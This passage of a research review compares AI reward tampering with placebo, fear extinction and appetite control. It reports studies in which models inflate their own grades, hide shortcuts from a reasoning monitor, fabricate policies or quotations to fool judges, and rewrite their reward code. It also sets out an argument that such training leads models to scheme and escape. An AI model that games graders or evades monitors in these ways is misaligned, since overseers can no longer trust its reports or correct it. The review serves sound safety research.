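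Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic. The same model wrote a short criticism of each solution, and the judge read both before voting. If the solution received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic was rewarded for exposing errors. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more than a slightly higher peak where nobody has the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

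The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing very long criticisms, and the method worked only after the researchers limited them to 150 words. When the judge was weakened, the critic made up quotations and the judge accepted them as real.

A more direct solution might be to let the judge reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason step by step with judges that give a score immediately. They trained both kinds to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then had that model grade the agents trained with each judge. Agents trained with the immediate judges showed the familiar pattern of full marks from their own judge and falling marks from the larger model. Agents trained with reasoning judges got high marks from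 both.

Liu and colleagues found the reason for the high marks when they read the answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The agent, based on a small Llama model, refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned essays on this subject. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this strategy. Rewriting the larger model's instructions to warn against the trick did not help.

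The same agent beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where the judge was GPT-4.1, a model the agent had never trained against. This weakens the method of measuring true quality with a second learned model, which much of this research relies on, including Gao's. A rising score can mean that the agent has learned to exploit both models. Wang and Kenton's team avoided this problem by using maths problems with known answers.

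### The agent's own grades

Designers could also leave out the judge and let the agent grade its own work. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news stories in one sentence each. An outside program scored the answers, rating summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary.

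The experiment had three conditions:

- In "Control", the model answered and got the outside score as its reward.
- In "Honest", the model answered and then graded itself from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the outside score.
- In "Selfgrade", the model did the same, and its own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from what the grade was used for.

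In theory, a model rewarded with its own grade should learn to always write "1". Accurate grading gets it a reward equal to its true score, say 0.2, while writing "1" gets it 1 whatever its answer. The reward depends only on the grade, much as the output of Byrnes's enzyme circuit would depend only on the predictor if its innate part always deferred to it.

Llama behaved as the theory predicts. On the summaries in Selfgrade, its reward quickly rose to about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, so letting the grade set the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation in Selfgrade.

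Overconfidence may not explain all of the remaining 0.55. Two good summaries of the same story can use different words, so a model could reasonably give a decent summary a much higher grade than the word-matching program did. The Honest condition also didn't reward accurate grades, so training put no pressure on the model to correct them. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in Honest was close to zero or negative. In Selfgrade, inflation on the reviews was about 0.20.

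A model can inflate its grades and still do the task. In Selfgrade, Mistral got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Its reward no longer depended on being right, so this accuracy probably came from skills it already had.

One way to repair self-grading is to check the grade against the truth. Suppose the reward is

1 − (c − y)²

where c is the model's stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that has a 50 per cent chance of being right does best by saying so, and gets 0.75. Always claiming full confidence would get it only 0.5 on average. But if the model refuses to answer and states a confidence of zero, it is certain to be "wrong", and gets 1. This rule makes grades accurate without making answers good. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes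 a related failure under a different reward of this general kind. By the end of its training, a small Qwen model was choosing not to offer educated guesses on some questions because this served its reward better.

### Confidence and majority answers

A reward can depend on the agent's own output without asking for a grade. In majority voting, the agent answers the same question several times, and a simple formula assigns the rewards:

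reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

If five of eight attempts at the pictures problem give 41, those five get a reward of 1. Other formulas give more reward when a language model, as it writes, concentrates its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) on a few options, which indicates confidence. This kind of training needs no human or outside judge, so it is cheap and works on questions that nobody has answered.

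Rewarding a model for its confidence, or for agreement among its own answers, can improve accuracy at first because both correlate with being right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 per cent of its attempts. The right answer usually wins a vote among those attempts, training strengthens it, and the model may end up giving it every time. If the model is right in 30 per cent of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 50 per cent, the same training removes the right answer. Overall accuracy improves as long as the most common answer is right on enough questions.

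This kind of gain is limited, because the model gives its most likely answer more often but doesn't learn a better one. Wang observed this in training with a judge. After 50 steps under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 percentage points when it picked its words partly at random. When it always picked the most probable word, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Training had mostly made its partly random answers more like the ones it gave when it always picked the most probable word.

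After the early gains, training continues to reward agreement and confidence, whether or not they still go with being right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five rewards of this type on a small Qwen model and concludes that all of them eventually collapse, whatever the training settings. How they fail depends on the formula:

- One formula rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 0.35 and fifty have 0.005. The model learned to write very short answers.
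- Averaging over the tokens removes that advantage but creates another. If ten uncertain tokens have an average probability of 0.7, adding ninety repetitive ones at 0.99 raises the average to 0.96. The model learned to pad its answers with repetition.
- Majority voting, and a measure called self-certainty that compares the model's probabilities with an even spread over all tokens, lasted longest. They lost accuracy gradually and had not collapsed after one pass through the training problems.

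Majority voting can still fail completely if training goes on long enough. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of training on science questions. One question was about preparing a sugar solution, and the other was about the top speed of a wheel. The model reached the right answers in its written reasoning, 68.4 grams and τ<sub>0</sub>/k (the driving torque divided by the friction constant), but then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. Every other attempt also ended in 0, so the vote was unanimous and the reward was 1.

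The model could evidently still solve these problems. Training had changed the final answer, the only part the vote counts, so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. Giving the same answer to every problem is the easiest way to guarantee agreement. The formula can't penalise this, because it gives a unanimous wrong answer the same reward as a unanimous right one. Belief-based reward, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, was meant to avoid this problem by scoring outcomes with the agent's current model, whereas majority voting rewards whatever answers the agent later learns to give.

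### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, or have another program read it, partly to check whether the model took an improper shortcut, such as copying an expected result instead of computing it. The reasoning then works as a sensor whose output is written by the model being monitored.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this sensor accidentally became part of the reward. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts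 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The 61 per cent is a count of words, not shortcuts. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so it had probably also become briefer about the ones it mentioned. Anyone who monitored only the words would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer.

The reasoning changed more than the behaviour because there were two ways to avoid the penalty, and one of them was much cheaper. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.5:

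| What the model does | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the model could take shortcuts only by writing about them, the penalty would work, since the model would earn 0.6 without the shortcut and 0.5 with it. Once the model sometimes takes a shortcut without mentioning it, training reinforces that behavior most, because it avoids the penalty and keeps the extra 0.4 in task reward. This can happen only if the model can carry out the shortcut without writing about it. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which may make it easier for a model to learn to leave shortcuts out.

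Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from only one small run of each kind.

Baum (2026) generalizes the argument in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. If an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule, training can favour breaking the rule whenever doing so still earns more reward on average. The agent learns to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as information about what its designers want. Baum also argues that the reward can favour self-serving reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning directly, because reasoning that justifies such a violation leads to more reward.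 Not penalizing the reasoning would therefore remove the direct pressure to hide shortcuts, but it would not guarantee honest reasoning.

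## Are placebo, extinction and appetite control forms of reward tampering?

Language models have learned to forge a judge's comments and to inflate their own grades. In both cases something learned changed what determined the reward, and the same may be true of a person who expects a cream to relieve pain. But a robot that turns on the heating also changes what its thermometer reads, and nobody would call that tampering. Four questions help to separate these cases:

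- Input: does something learned change a signal that the reward rule reads?
- Accuracy: does the signal then misreport the state it should measure?
- Motive: does the change happen because it raises reward, either by choice or through training?
- Purpose: does the change defeat what the signal is for?

For the robot that turns on the heating, the answers are "yes" on input and motive and "no" on accuracy and purpose. For the robot with the hot cup, all four answers are "yes".

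| Case | Changes a reward input? | Misreports the state? | Happens because it raises reward? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo relief | Possibly | Often | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Fear extinction | Probably | Usually not | No | Usually not |
| Fall in hunger signal before eating | Probably | Briefly, at most | Probably not | No |
| Agent puts a bucket over its head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
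| Model inflates its own grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model gives a judge empty phrases | Only as designers allow | The judge's score does | Yes | Yes |
| Model rewrites its reward function | No, it changes the rule | Does not apply | Probably | Yes |

None of the brain cases gets a plain "yes" on input, because researchers measured ratings, behaviour and neural activity and not the reward itself.

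In a training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the model ended up writing little more than empty openers such as "Solution", which an AI judge kept rewarding. The judge's input was accurate but its scores were too high, so this is reward-model exploitation rather than a false input.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the 2024 experiment behind the rewriting case, in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, under artificial conditions, but retraining the models not to game tasks did not eliminate it. Because training had never rewarded the rewriting itself, the "probably" under motive is an inference from the habits that training had rewarded.

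Behaviour alone can be a poor guide to motive. In a game in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, a Qwen model got top marks for not resisting a shutdown switch. The model had mistaken the switch for something to collect, walked into it, and concluded that the switch "must have been picked up".

### Extinction and hunger

A rat that freezes at a tone which no longer precedes a shock is making a mistake, and extinction corrects it. Extinction is therefore closer to recalibrating a thermometer than to falsifying its reading.

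The learning rule behind extinction responds to both positive and negative prediction errors. A missing shock produces a positive error, which could suggest that reward drives extinction. But if the tone has come to predict an outcome of only −0.2 and a shock worth −1 follows, the error is −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8, and the rat becomes more afraid. A process that changed the prediction to gain reward would learn from positive errors and ignore negative ones.

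The mice that learned to ignore a looming shadow are a harder case. They learned correctly that the shadow was harmless in the laboratory, but ignoring a shadow in a field with owls could get them killed. Whether a learned correction improves accuracy therefore depends on where the animal uses it.

Whether appetite control is a form of reward tampering depends on what hunger neurons signal. If they track the body's current energy supply, the drop in their activity before the first bite is inaccurate. If they predict how much hunger will remain after the meal, which fits the experiments better, the drop is accurate whenever food follows.

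Mice probably don't lower the signal for relief. If they did, they might seek out the sight and smell of food without eating, but hungry mice do eat, and they failed to learn simple tasks that switched the neurons off. The table has "probably not" rather than "no" under motive because other experiments suggest that activity in these neurons is unpleasant.

### Why placebo comes closest

People with the placebo cream felt less pain from the same heat. If pain should measure heat or damage, their pain misreported it.

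But pain may not be that kind of measurement. Klein (2023), in *Transduction, Calibration, and the Penetrability of Pain*, retells a medical case report about a builder who jumped onto a 15-centimetre nail. The nail went through his boot, and its slightest movement hurt so much that doctors sedated him. When they took off the boot, they found that the nail had passed between his toes without injuring his foot.

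Klein compares the brain's influence on pain to a computer adjusting the gain on a microphone. The pain system has to work even when injury may have damaged its sensors. A weak signal from the foot could mean that a nerve is cut, so it makes sense for the brain to take into account the sight of a nail in the foot. It can also make sense for the brain to turn pain down. Severe injuries are often painless at first, sometimes for hours. Klein agrees with the pain researcher Patrick Wall that this helps an injured animal reach safety, because pain limits movement.

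On this account, the brain adjusts pain all the time, so pain has no unadjusted reading to compare it with, unlike a wall thermometer, which has a correct reading.

The account fits painless injury better than it fits placebo creams. Klein places the adjustment mainly in the spinal cord, but the large scanning studies found little change in incoming pain signals, and Klein accepts that some placebo effects arise later in processing. A sensible adjustment can also rest on false information. If the brain turns pain down because help has arrived, an inert cream is a false sign of help, which is why the table has "often" under accuracy.

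These cases look much less like tampering when we consider motive. The builder's false belief caused him severe pain, and a brain that adjusted its signals to gain reward would not do that. People with phantom limb pain know that the arm is gone and badly want the pain to stop, but Klein points out that neither the knowledge nor the wish relieves it.

Reward could still play a part by reinforcing actions that change the signal. Someone who feels relief after taking a sham tablet is more likely to take another, even if they don't know how the tablet brings relief.

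Purpose is the hardest of the four to judge from experiments, because the heat they use is brief and safe. Feeling less pain does the volunteer no harm, whereas someone with a twisted ankle who feels less pain may walk on it and make the injury worse.

### Whose purpose?

We can talk about the function of an evolved part even though evolution, unlike the designer of a thermometer, has no intentions. On the selectionist account of function discussed in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)* (2013), the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping led selection to preserve hearts.

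Pain has a function in this sense, and so do the nerve pathways through which the brain adjusts it. Natural selection shaped them together, so the brain's influence can be part of how the pain signal works. AI designers seldom intend an agent to adjust the sensor that determines its reward. When they do, as with a robot that turns its head, the adjustment isn't tampering.

An evolved function can still fail when the world changes. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) describes the taste for sugar as a rule to eat something immediately if it tastes sweet. The rule worked because sweet foods reliably contained calories. Calorie-free sweeteners break that link, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* (2025) explains.

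Choosing a diet drink for its taste gets a "yes" on all four questions if we judge purpose by what natural selection favoured. But the person may be trying to lose weight, in which case the false signal serves their purpose well. Similarly, ordinary painkillers weaken a warning, but usually one the patient has already heeded.

A person can reasonably override the function an innate signal evolved to serve in this way, because nobody relies on that function, but an agent that overrides its designer's purpose fails the people who depend on it.

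### How much pressure falls on the flaws?

Most reward rules have flaws that cause no trouble until something selects for them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a program can write three answers:

| Answer | How often the program writes it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
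| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B, which together make up 98 per cent of the answers. If the program writes a single answer, its average quality is 0.74. If it writes five and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, because A usually wins. If it writes 100, at least one C turns up 87 per cent of the time, and the average falls to 0.47 because the reward wrongly ranks C above A.

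Reinforcement learning can select very strongly for high reward. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a language model to produce text that a leading reward model would score highly, whether or not the text meant anything. Its gibberish scored 43.78 on average, while answers from GPT-5 scored 17.48.

The search does not have to be deliberate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions began using more citations and legal jargon, and its answers grew by 86 words on average. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points.

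Much of the brain's learning works differently. The predictors in Byrnes's model learn to match what happens next, so nothing pushes them towards errors that would feel good. A rubber spider can startle almost anyone by triggering a mistaken response in the midbrain, but few people seek out such objects.

People look for things that taste good, though, and companies do much of that searching for them. Chocolate makers have fine-tuned their recipes for maximum effect, according to *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* (2022). *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* (2026) describes products with combinations of fat, sugar and salt that whole foods rarely contain. A company tries many recipes and keeps the ones that sell, much as training keeps the behaviour that scores well. The resulting foods can exploit the flaw in the signal without any eater understanding it or looking for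 it.

A supernormal stimulus triggers a stronger response than its natural counterpart. For example, a cuckoo chick's begging call can make its host parents feed it at the expense of their own young. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) reports that rats preferred an intensely sweet taste to cocaine. It suggests that very sweet drinks are supernormal stimuli for people, whose sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce.

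The human examples correspond to different AI failures. Cheesecake contains the sugar and fat it tastes of, so overeating it exploits a flaw in the reward rule, much as an AI does when it pads its answers because a reward model scores longer ones higher. A calorie-free sweetener produces a false reading, as a covered sensor does. Everitt and colleagues treat pleasure-giving drugs as a way of increasing reward directly, like the electrodes in rats' brains. They count virtual reality as real input tampering, because people build it partly to make their own reward functions respond as if they were somewhere more interesting.

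It is less clear how much harm this does. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* reports fairly good evidence that very palatable food can override fullness, but researchers dispute whether such food is addictive. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017) says they also still debate whether seeking supernormal stimuli is maladaptive. In a 2023 interview with the University of Bonn, a researcher says more generally that pressure to do well on an imperfect measure need not make the measure useless, because other forces can limit that pressure. For example, a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go out of business.

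Developers can also repair a reward model by retraining it with new human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline in quality, but that each round of retraining helps less than the last. Retraining is still faster than evolution, which can repair a taste for sugar only over many generations.

### What can the learner reach?

People can't edit their hypothalamus just by thinking. They need a drug, an electrode or a well-designed recipe, which other people usually have to invent. A software agent, by contrast, may have permission to edit the files that contain its tests, its records and even its reward code.

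In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why edits to a reward function are especially dangerous. The reward function can correct an agent's ordinary mistakes afterwards, but if the mistake is a permanent change to the reward function itself, the original function is no longer there to correct it.

Designers control much of this access. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or tampering with the functions that scored their work. Simple changes that secured the environment cut cheating by 88 per cent without reducing the models' success at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low rate may only mean that the tasks were easy to complete honestly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a cheating rate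 also state whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code.

Thaman's results suggest that training, as well as access, affects how often models cheat. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. This compares only one pair of related models.

Drugs give people something like direct access to their reward machinery, but many people still refuse them. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, in which people avoid trying an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. This protection requires foreseeing the danger, which an agent that acts at random in training doesn't do.

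### Which inferences carry over to AI?

In extinction, a learned model can change what an innate circuit receives and make the animal's reactions more accurate. So we can't conclude that an AI is tampering just because its learned model affects its reward inputs. We would also need to know whether the inputs became less accurate and whether training rewarded the error.

The hunger experiments support the narrower inference that a forecast can safely stand in for a measurement for a few minutes if the measurement then arrives and replaces it. They don't show that forecasts are safe in an AI system that never checks them against a measurement.

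People seldom succeed in wishing their pain away, because of how the brain's predictors learn and because people can't reach the circuits directly. An AI's designers may give it a different learning rule and much more access to its reward inputs, so we can't infer from the human case that AI systems will seldom tamper with their rewards.

Placebo is also weak evidence that AI systems will tamper with their reward inputs, since the brain doesn't seem to produce the relief to gain reward. Sweeteners and engineered foods are better evidence, because they show that a fixed rule can work for a very long time and then fail within a few generations once someone has a reason to search for its flaws.

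## Is it a hazard or a useful flexibility to let a learned model feed a fixed reward rule?

A reward rule that ignored everything its owner had learned would be hard to fool, but it would also miss a lot. In Byrnes's example, an innate circuit can detect a large spider in plain view, but not one that is nearby and out of sight. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, people could stop feeling bad by closing their eyes. They stay worried because their beliefs also affect how they feel.

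In two proposed designs, learned beliefs feed into the reward calculation and only the rule is fixed. One is Byrnes's theory of the brain, which he thinks AI designers might borrow. The other is a plan for AI by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

### Turning a thought into a few numbers

In Byrnes's design, the learned predictors (his Thought Assessors) translate a thought into a few standard quantities, such as how much salt, food or pain to expect. The innate rule can't interpret the thought itself, but it can combine these numbers with information from the body. Byrnes describes this in words. The simplest formula for it would be a weighted sum:

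reward for a thought = (w<sub>food</sub> × expected food) + (w<sub>pain</sub> × expected pain) + …

where the weights depend on the state of the body. Suppose someone thinks of ordering a large pizza, and the predictors put out 8 for food and 1 for stomach ache. If the person is hungry, the weights might be +1 and −2, which gives a reward of 8 − 2 = 6. If the person is already full, the weight on food might drop to −1, and the reward to −8 − 2 = −10. The predictions are the same both times, so the person doesn't have to relearn anything.

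In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes sees two advantages for AI. Designers could look at the predictors' outputs to see why a plan appeals to the agent, and they could change its motives immediately by changing the weights. He says he has no detailed plan for which quantities an AI would need.

Byrnes calls this kind of reward partially grounded. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward comes entirely from the world, and only the forecast of reward depends on what the agent believes. A partially grounded reward depends on both. When someone thinks of eating a salty cracker, the prediction that it will provide salt is learned and could be wrong, but the brainstem and hypothalamus detect directly whether the body is short of salt.

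He suggests a partially grounded reward as a compromise. An agent that plans by thinking needs many reward signals per second, and people can't give accurate feedback that fast. A learned reward model is fast enough, but its scores are only as accurate as its training allows. A partially grounded reward is available for every thought and still depends partly on measurements.

### Reading the state directly

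*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that learns a world model and plans with it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the agent's cost module, which outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable" and covers things like damage to the agent or breaking a built-in constraint. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future states.

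To plan, the agent considers a series of actions, predicts the states they would lead to, and looks for the series with the lowest total cost:

total cost = C(s<sub>1</sub>) + C(s<sub>2</sub>) + … + C(s<sub>T</sub>)

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>T</sub> are the predicted states and C is the cost of each. Suppose a robot predicts that a shortcut over a wet floor will end in a fall, which costs 10, while the long way costs 2 in energy. It takes the long way without first having to fall.

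The hard-wired part has to read a state that the world model represents in its own learned way, which is difficult because nobody knows in advance which pattern will stand for "damage". Similarly, the genome can't specify which neurons will represent an admired scientist. Byrnes's predictors learn a translation, which can contain errors. LeCun's design needs a solution too. Byrnes has argued that the design would be as controllable as LeCun hopes only if someone solves the hard, open problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost.

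Researchers have since built parts of the plan. Their systems use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed representation of the next observation instead of every pixel. *VJEPA* (2026) explains that LeCun's proposal did not specify how to train such a model for planning. Later systems plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal:

cost = distance between the predicted state and the goal state

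The formula is fixed, but the learned representation determines which states count as close. For example, a robot separated from its goal by a thin wall might seem to have almost reached it. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues trained the representation so that distance approximates how hard it is to get from one state to another. This significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. Making the model's predictions more accurate may not be enough, since *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that accuracy one step ahead poorly predicts whether planning succeeds.

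These systems show that a simple fixed formula can guide plans made with a learned model. But the formula, a distance to a goal, is much simpler than the built-in discomforts LeCun described, so these systems do not yet test his cost module. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

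Better evidence that brains combine learned predictions with innate rules comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). Robinson and Berridge put tubes into the mouths of 12 rats to deliver a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. Before each dose of salt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever came out before a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

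After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable.

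The rats had never tasted strong salt while they needed it, so past rewards could not have taught them that it would be good. When they got the salt later that day, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do with pleasant tastes. Days later, once their salt levels had returned to normal, their attraction to the lever partly reversed, even though they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

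In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains this as a change in the innate response to the same prediction. Suppose the lever always makes the predictors output 9 for salt. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the reward changes from −9 to +9.

Robinson and Berridge use a different formula. Leaving out later rewards, it is

value of the cue now = learned value + log κ

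where κ depends on the state of the brain and body. Normally κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value, say −2. If a salt shortage raises κ to 100, the value becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6. This would make the sugar lever more attractive too if κ applied to every cue. But Robinson and Berridge also think that the salt lever brings back a memory of the salty taste itself, separate from the memory of disliking it. On both accounts, the rat combines something it has learned about the lever with the current state of its body.

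The experiment doesn't show that the rats were planning to get salt. The lever had never controlled the salt, so nibbling it didn't help them get any. One commentator has argued that a simpler learner could behave this way without planning if it stored what it had learned in a form it could reweigh when its needs changed. Robinson and Berridge add that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive.

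Rats are not always this flexible. Byrnes contrasts the result with work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then disconnected both and tested the rats when they were thirsty instead. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty, in which case they pressed it much more.

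Byrnes suggests that predictions of specific outcomes, such as salt, fade quickly if the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away. The salt arrived the instant the lever went back into the wall, but the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Another of Balleine's results supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they didn't open the flap. The innate response had adjusted to their new state only for the last step.

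This flexibility therefore saved the rats from learning by trial and error, but only for outcomes about to happen. An AI would need predictors that work over much longer plans, and the rat experiments give little reason to expect such predictors to be reliable.

### Rewarding motives as well as behaviour

Learned predictors would also let a reward rule respond to why an agent does something. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this matters for safety. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and their effects on the world. Game scores and reward models that score a chatbot's answers are both behaviorist in this sense.

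Designers can penalise an AI only for the lies they detect, so training reinforces "don't get caught" more consistently than "don't lie". Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught and eventually apply that lesson to much more serious deception, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gain power.

Designers could set traps in which the AI seems able to misbehave unobserved, and penalise it when it does. Byrnes replies with the example of a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the prison unguarded, with the door open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner will still get on the bus, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not make him want to stay.

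Learning algorithms can already handle exceptions to rules. In Pac-Man, for example, they can learn that touching a ghost is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. This weakens another hope, that AI will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them".

One reader objected that training usually rewards short-term results, so it would not reward a scheme that took years to succeed. Byrnes answered that people make plans far longer than anything they have been rewarded for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. The reader also argued that an imperfect AI monitor is enough if the agent can't systematically exploit it. Byrnes revised his essay in response and conceded that one of his supporting arguments was not decisive. He still thinks an imperfect monitor would leave the AI wanting to escape control,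 even if it prevented the escape.

The alternative is to base part of the reward on what the agent is thinking. People can feel guilty about a lie that nobody has noticed. Byrnes thinks human social instincts depend on learned predictors that give innate circuits a rough reading of the person's own thoughts. An AI's reward rule might similarly penalise a plan to deceive someone before the AI carried it out.

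Another reader pointed out that an AI could game this reward too, by learning to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it could learn to look honest from the outside. The reader still thought this reward would be better than one that responds only to behaviour. Byrnes partly agreed. He said that his argument also applies to at least some rewards on internal states, such as a reward for curiosity. He doesn't explain exactly in his essay how human social instincts would avoid the problem.

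When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, which supports the objection. A predictor that reads the network's internal activity might be harder to evade than one that reads its text. But training that rewards the agent for avoiding a certain output from the predictor can favour any way of avoiding it, including ways that leave the motive unchanged.

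### Rewards for daydreaming

The salt example also shows how a reward for thoughts can go wrong. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an essay he has since marked as outdated, Byrnes first proposed that a salt-deprived rat gets a reward whenever it imagines tasting salt. Commenters pointed out that if imagining salt were rewarding in itself, the rat could sit still and keep imagining it.

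Byrnes revised the proposal so that the reward depends on the change in how strongly the rat expects salt. Suppose the rat's expectation rises from 0 to 0.3 when it has the idea, giving a reward of 0.3, and then to 0.8 when the idea becomes a definite plan, giving a reward of 0.5. If the rat then drops the plan, its expectation returns to 0 and the reward is −0.8, so the rewards add up to zero.

Because of this, the rat can't collect endless reward by starting and dropping the same plan. But it may not learn to do anything useful. Metoyer's agents could gain only a limited total from resetting their needs, and they still failed to learn their task. The rat can also still get rewarded for a thought that raises its expectation of salt when no salt is coming, because it gets the reward immediately and loses it only when the expectation falls.

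### Better planning finds more mistakes

An agent that plans well considers many thoughts and acts on the one with the highest score. Like the program that wrote 100 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the agent is likely to find the rare thoughts that its predictors overrate. The predictors therefore have to be accurate about unusual thoughts as well as ordinary ones.

One remedy is to penalise plans whose results are uncertain. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes how JEPA planners do this:

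cost = C<sub>goal</sub> + β × C<sub>uncertainty</sub>

where β sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose one plan is expected to end at a distance of 2 from the goal with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another at a distance of 1 with an uncertainty of 3. If β is 1, the costs are 2.5 and 4, so the planner chooses the first plan, although the second seems to get closer.

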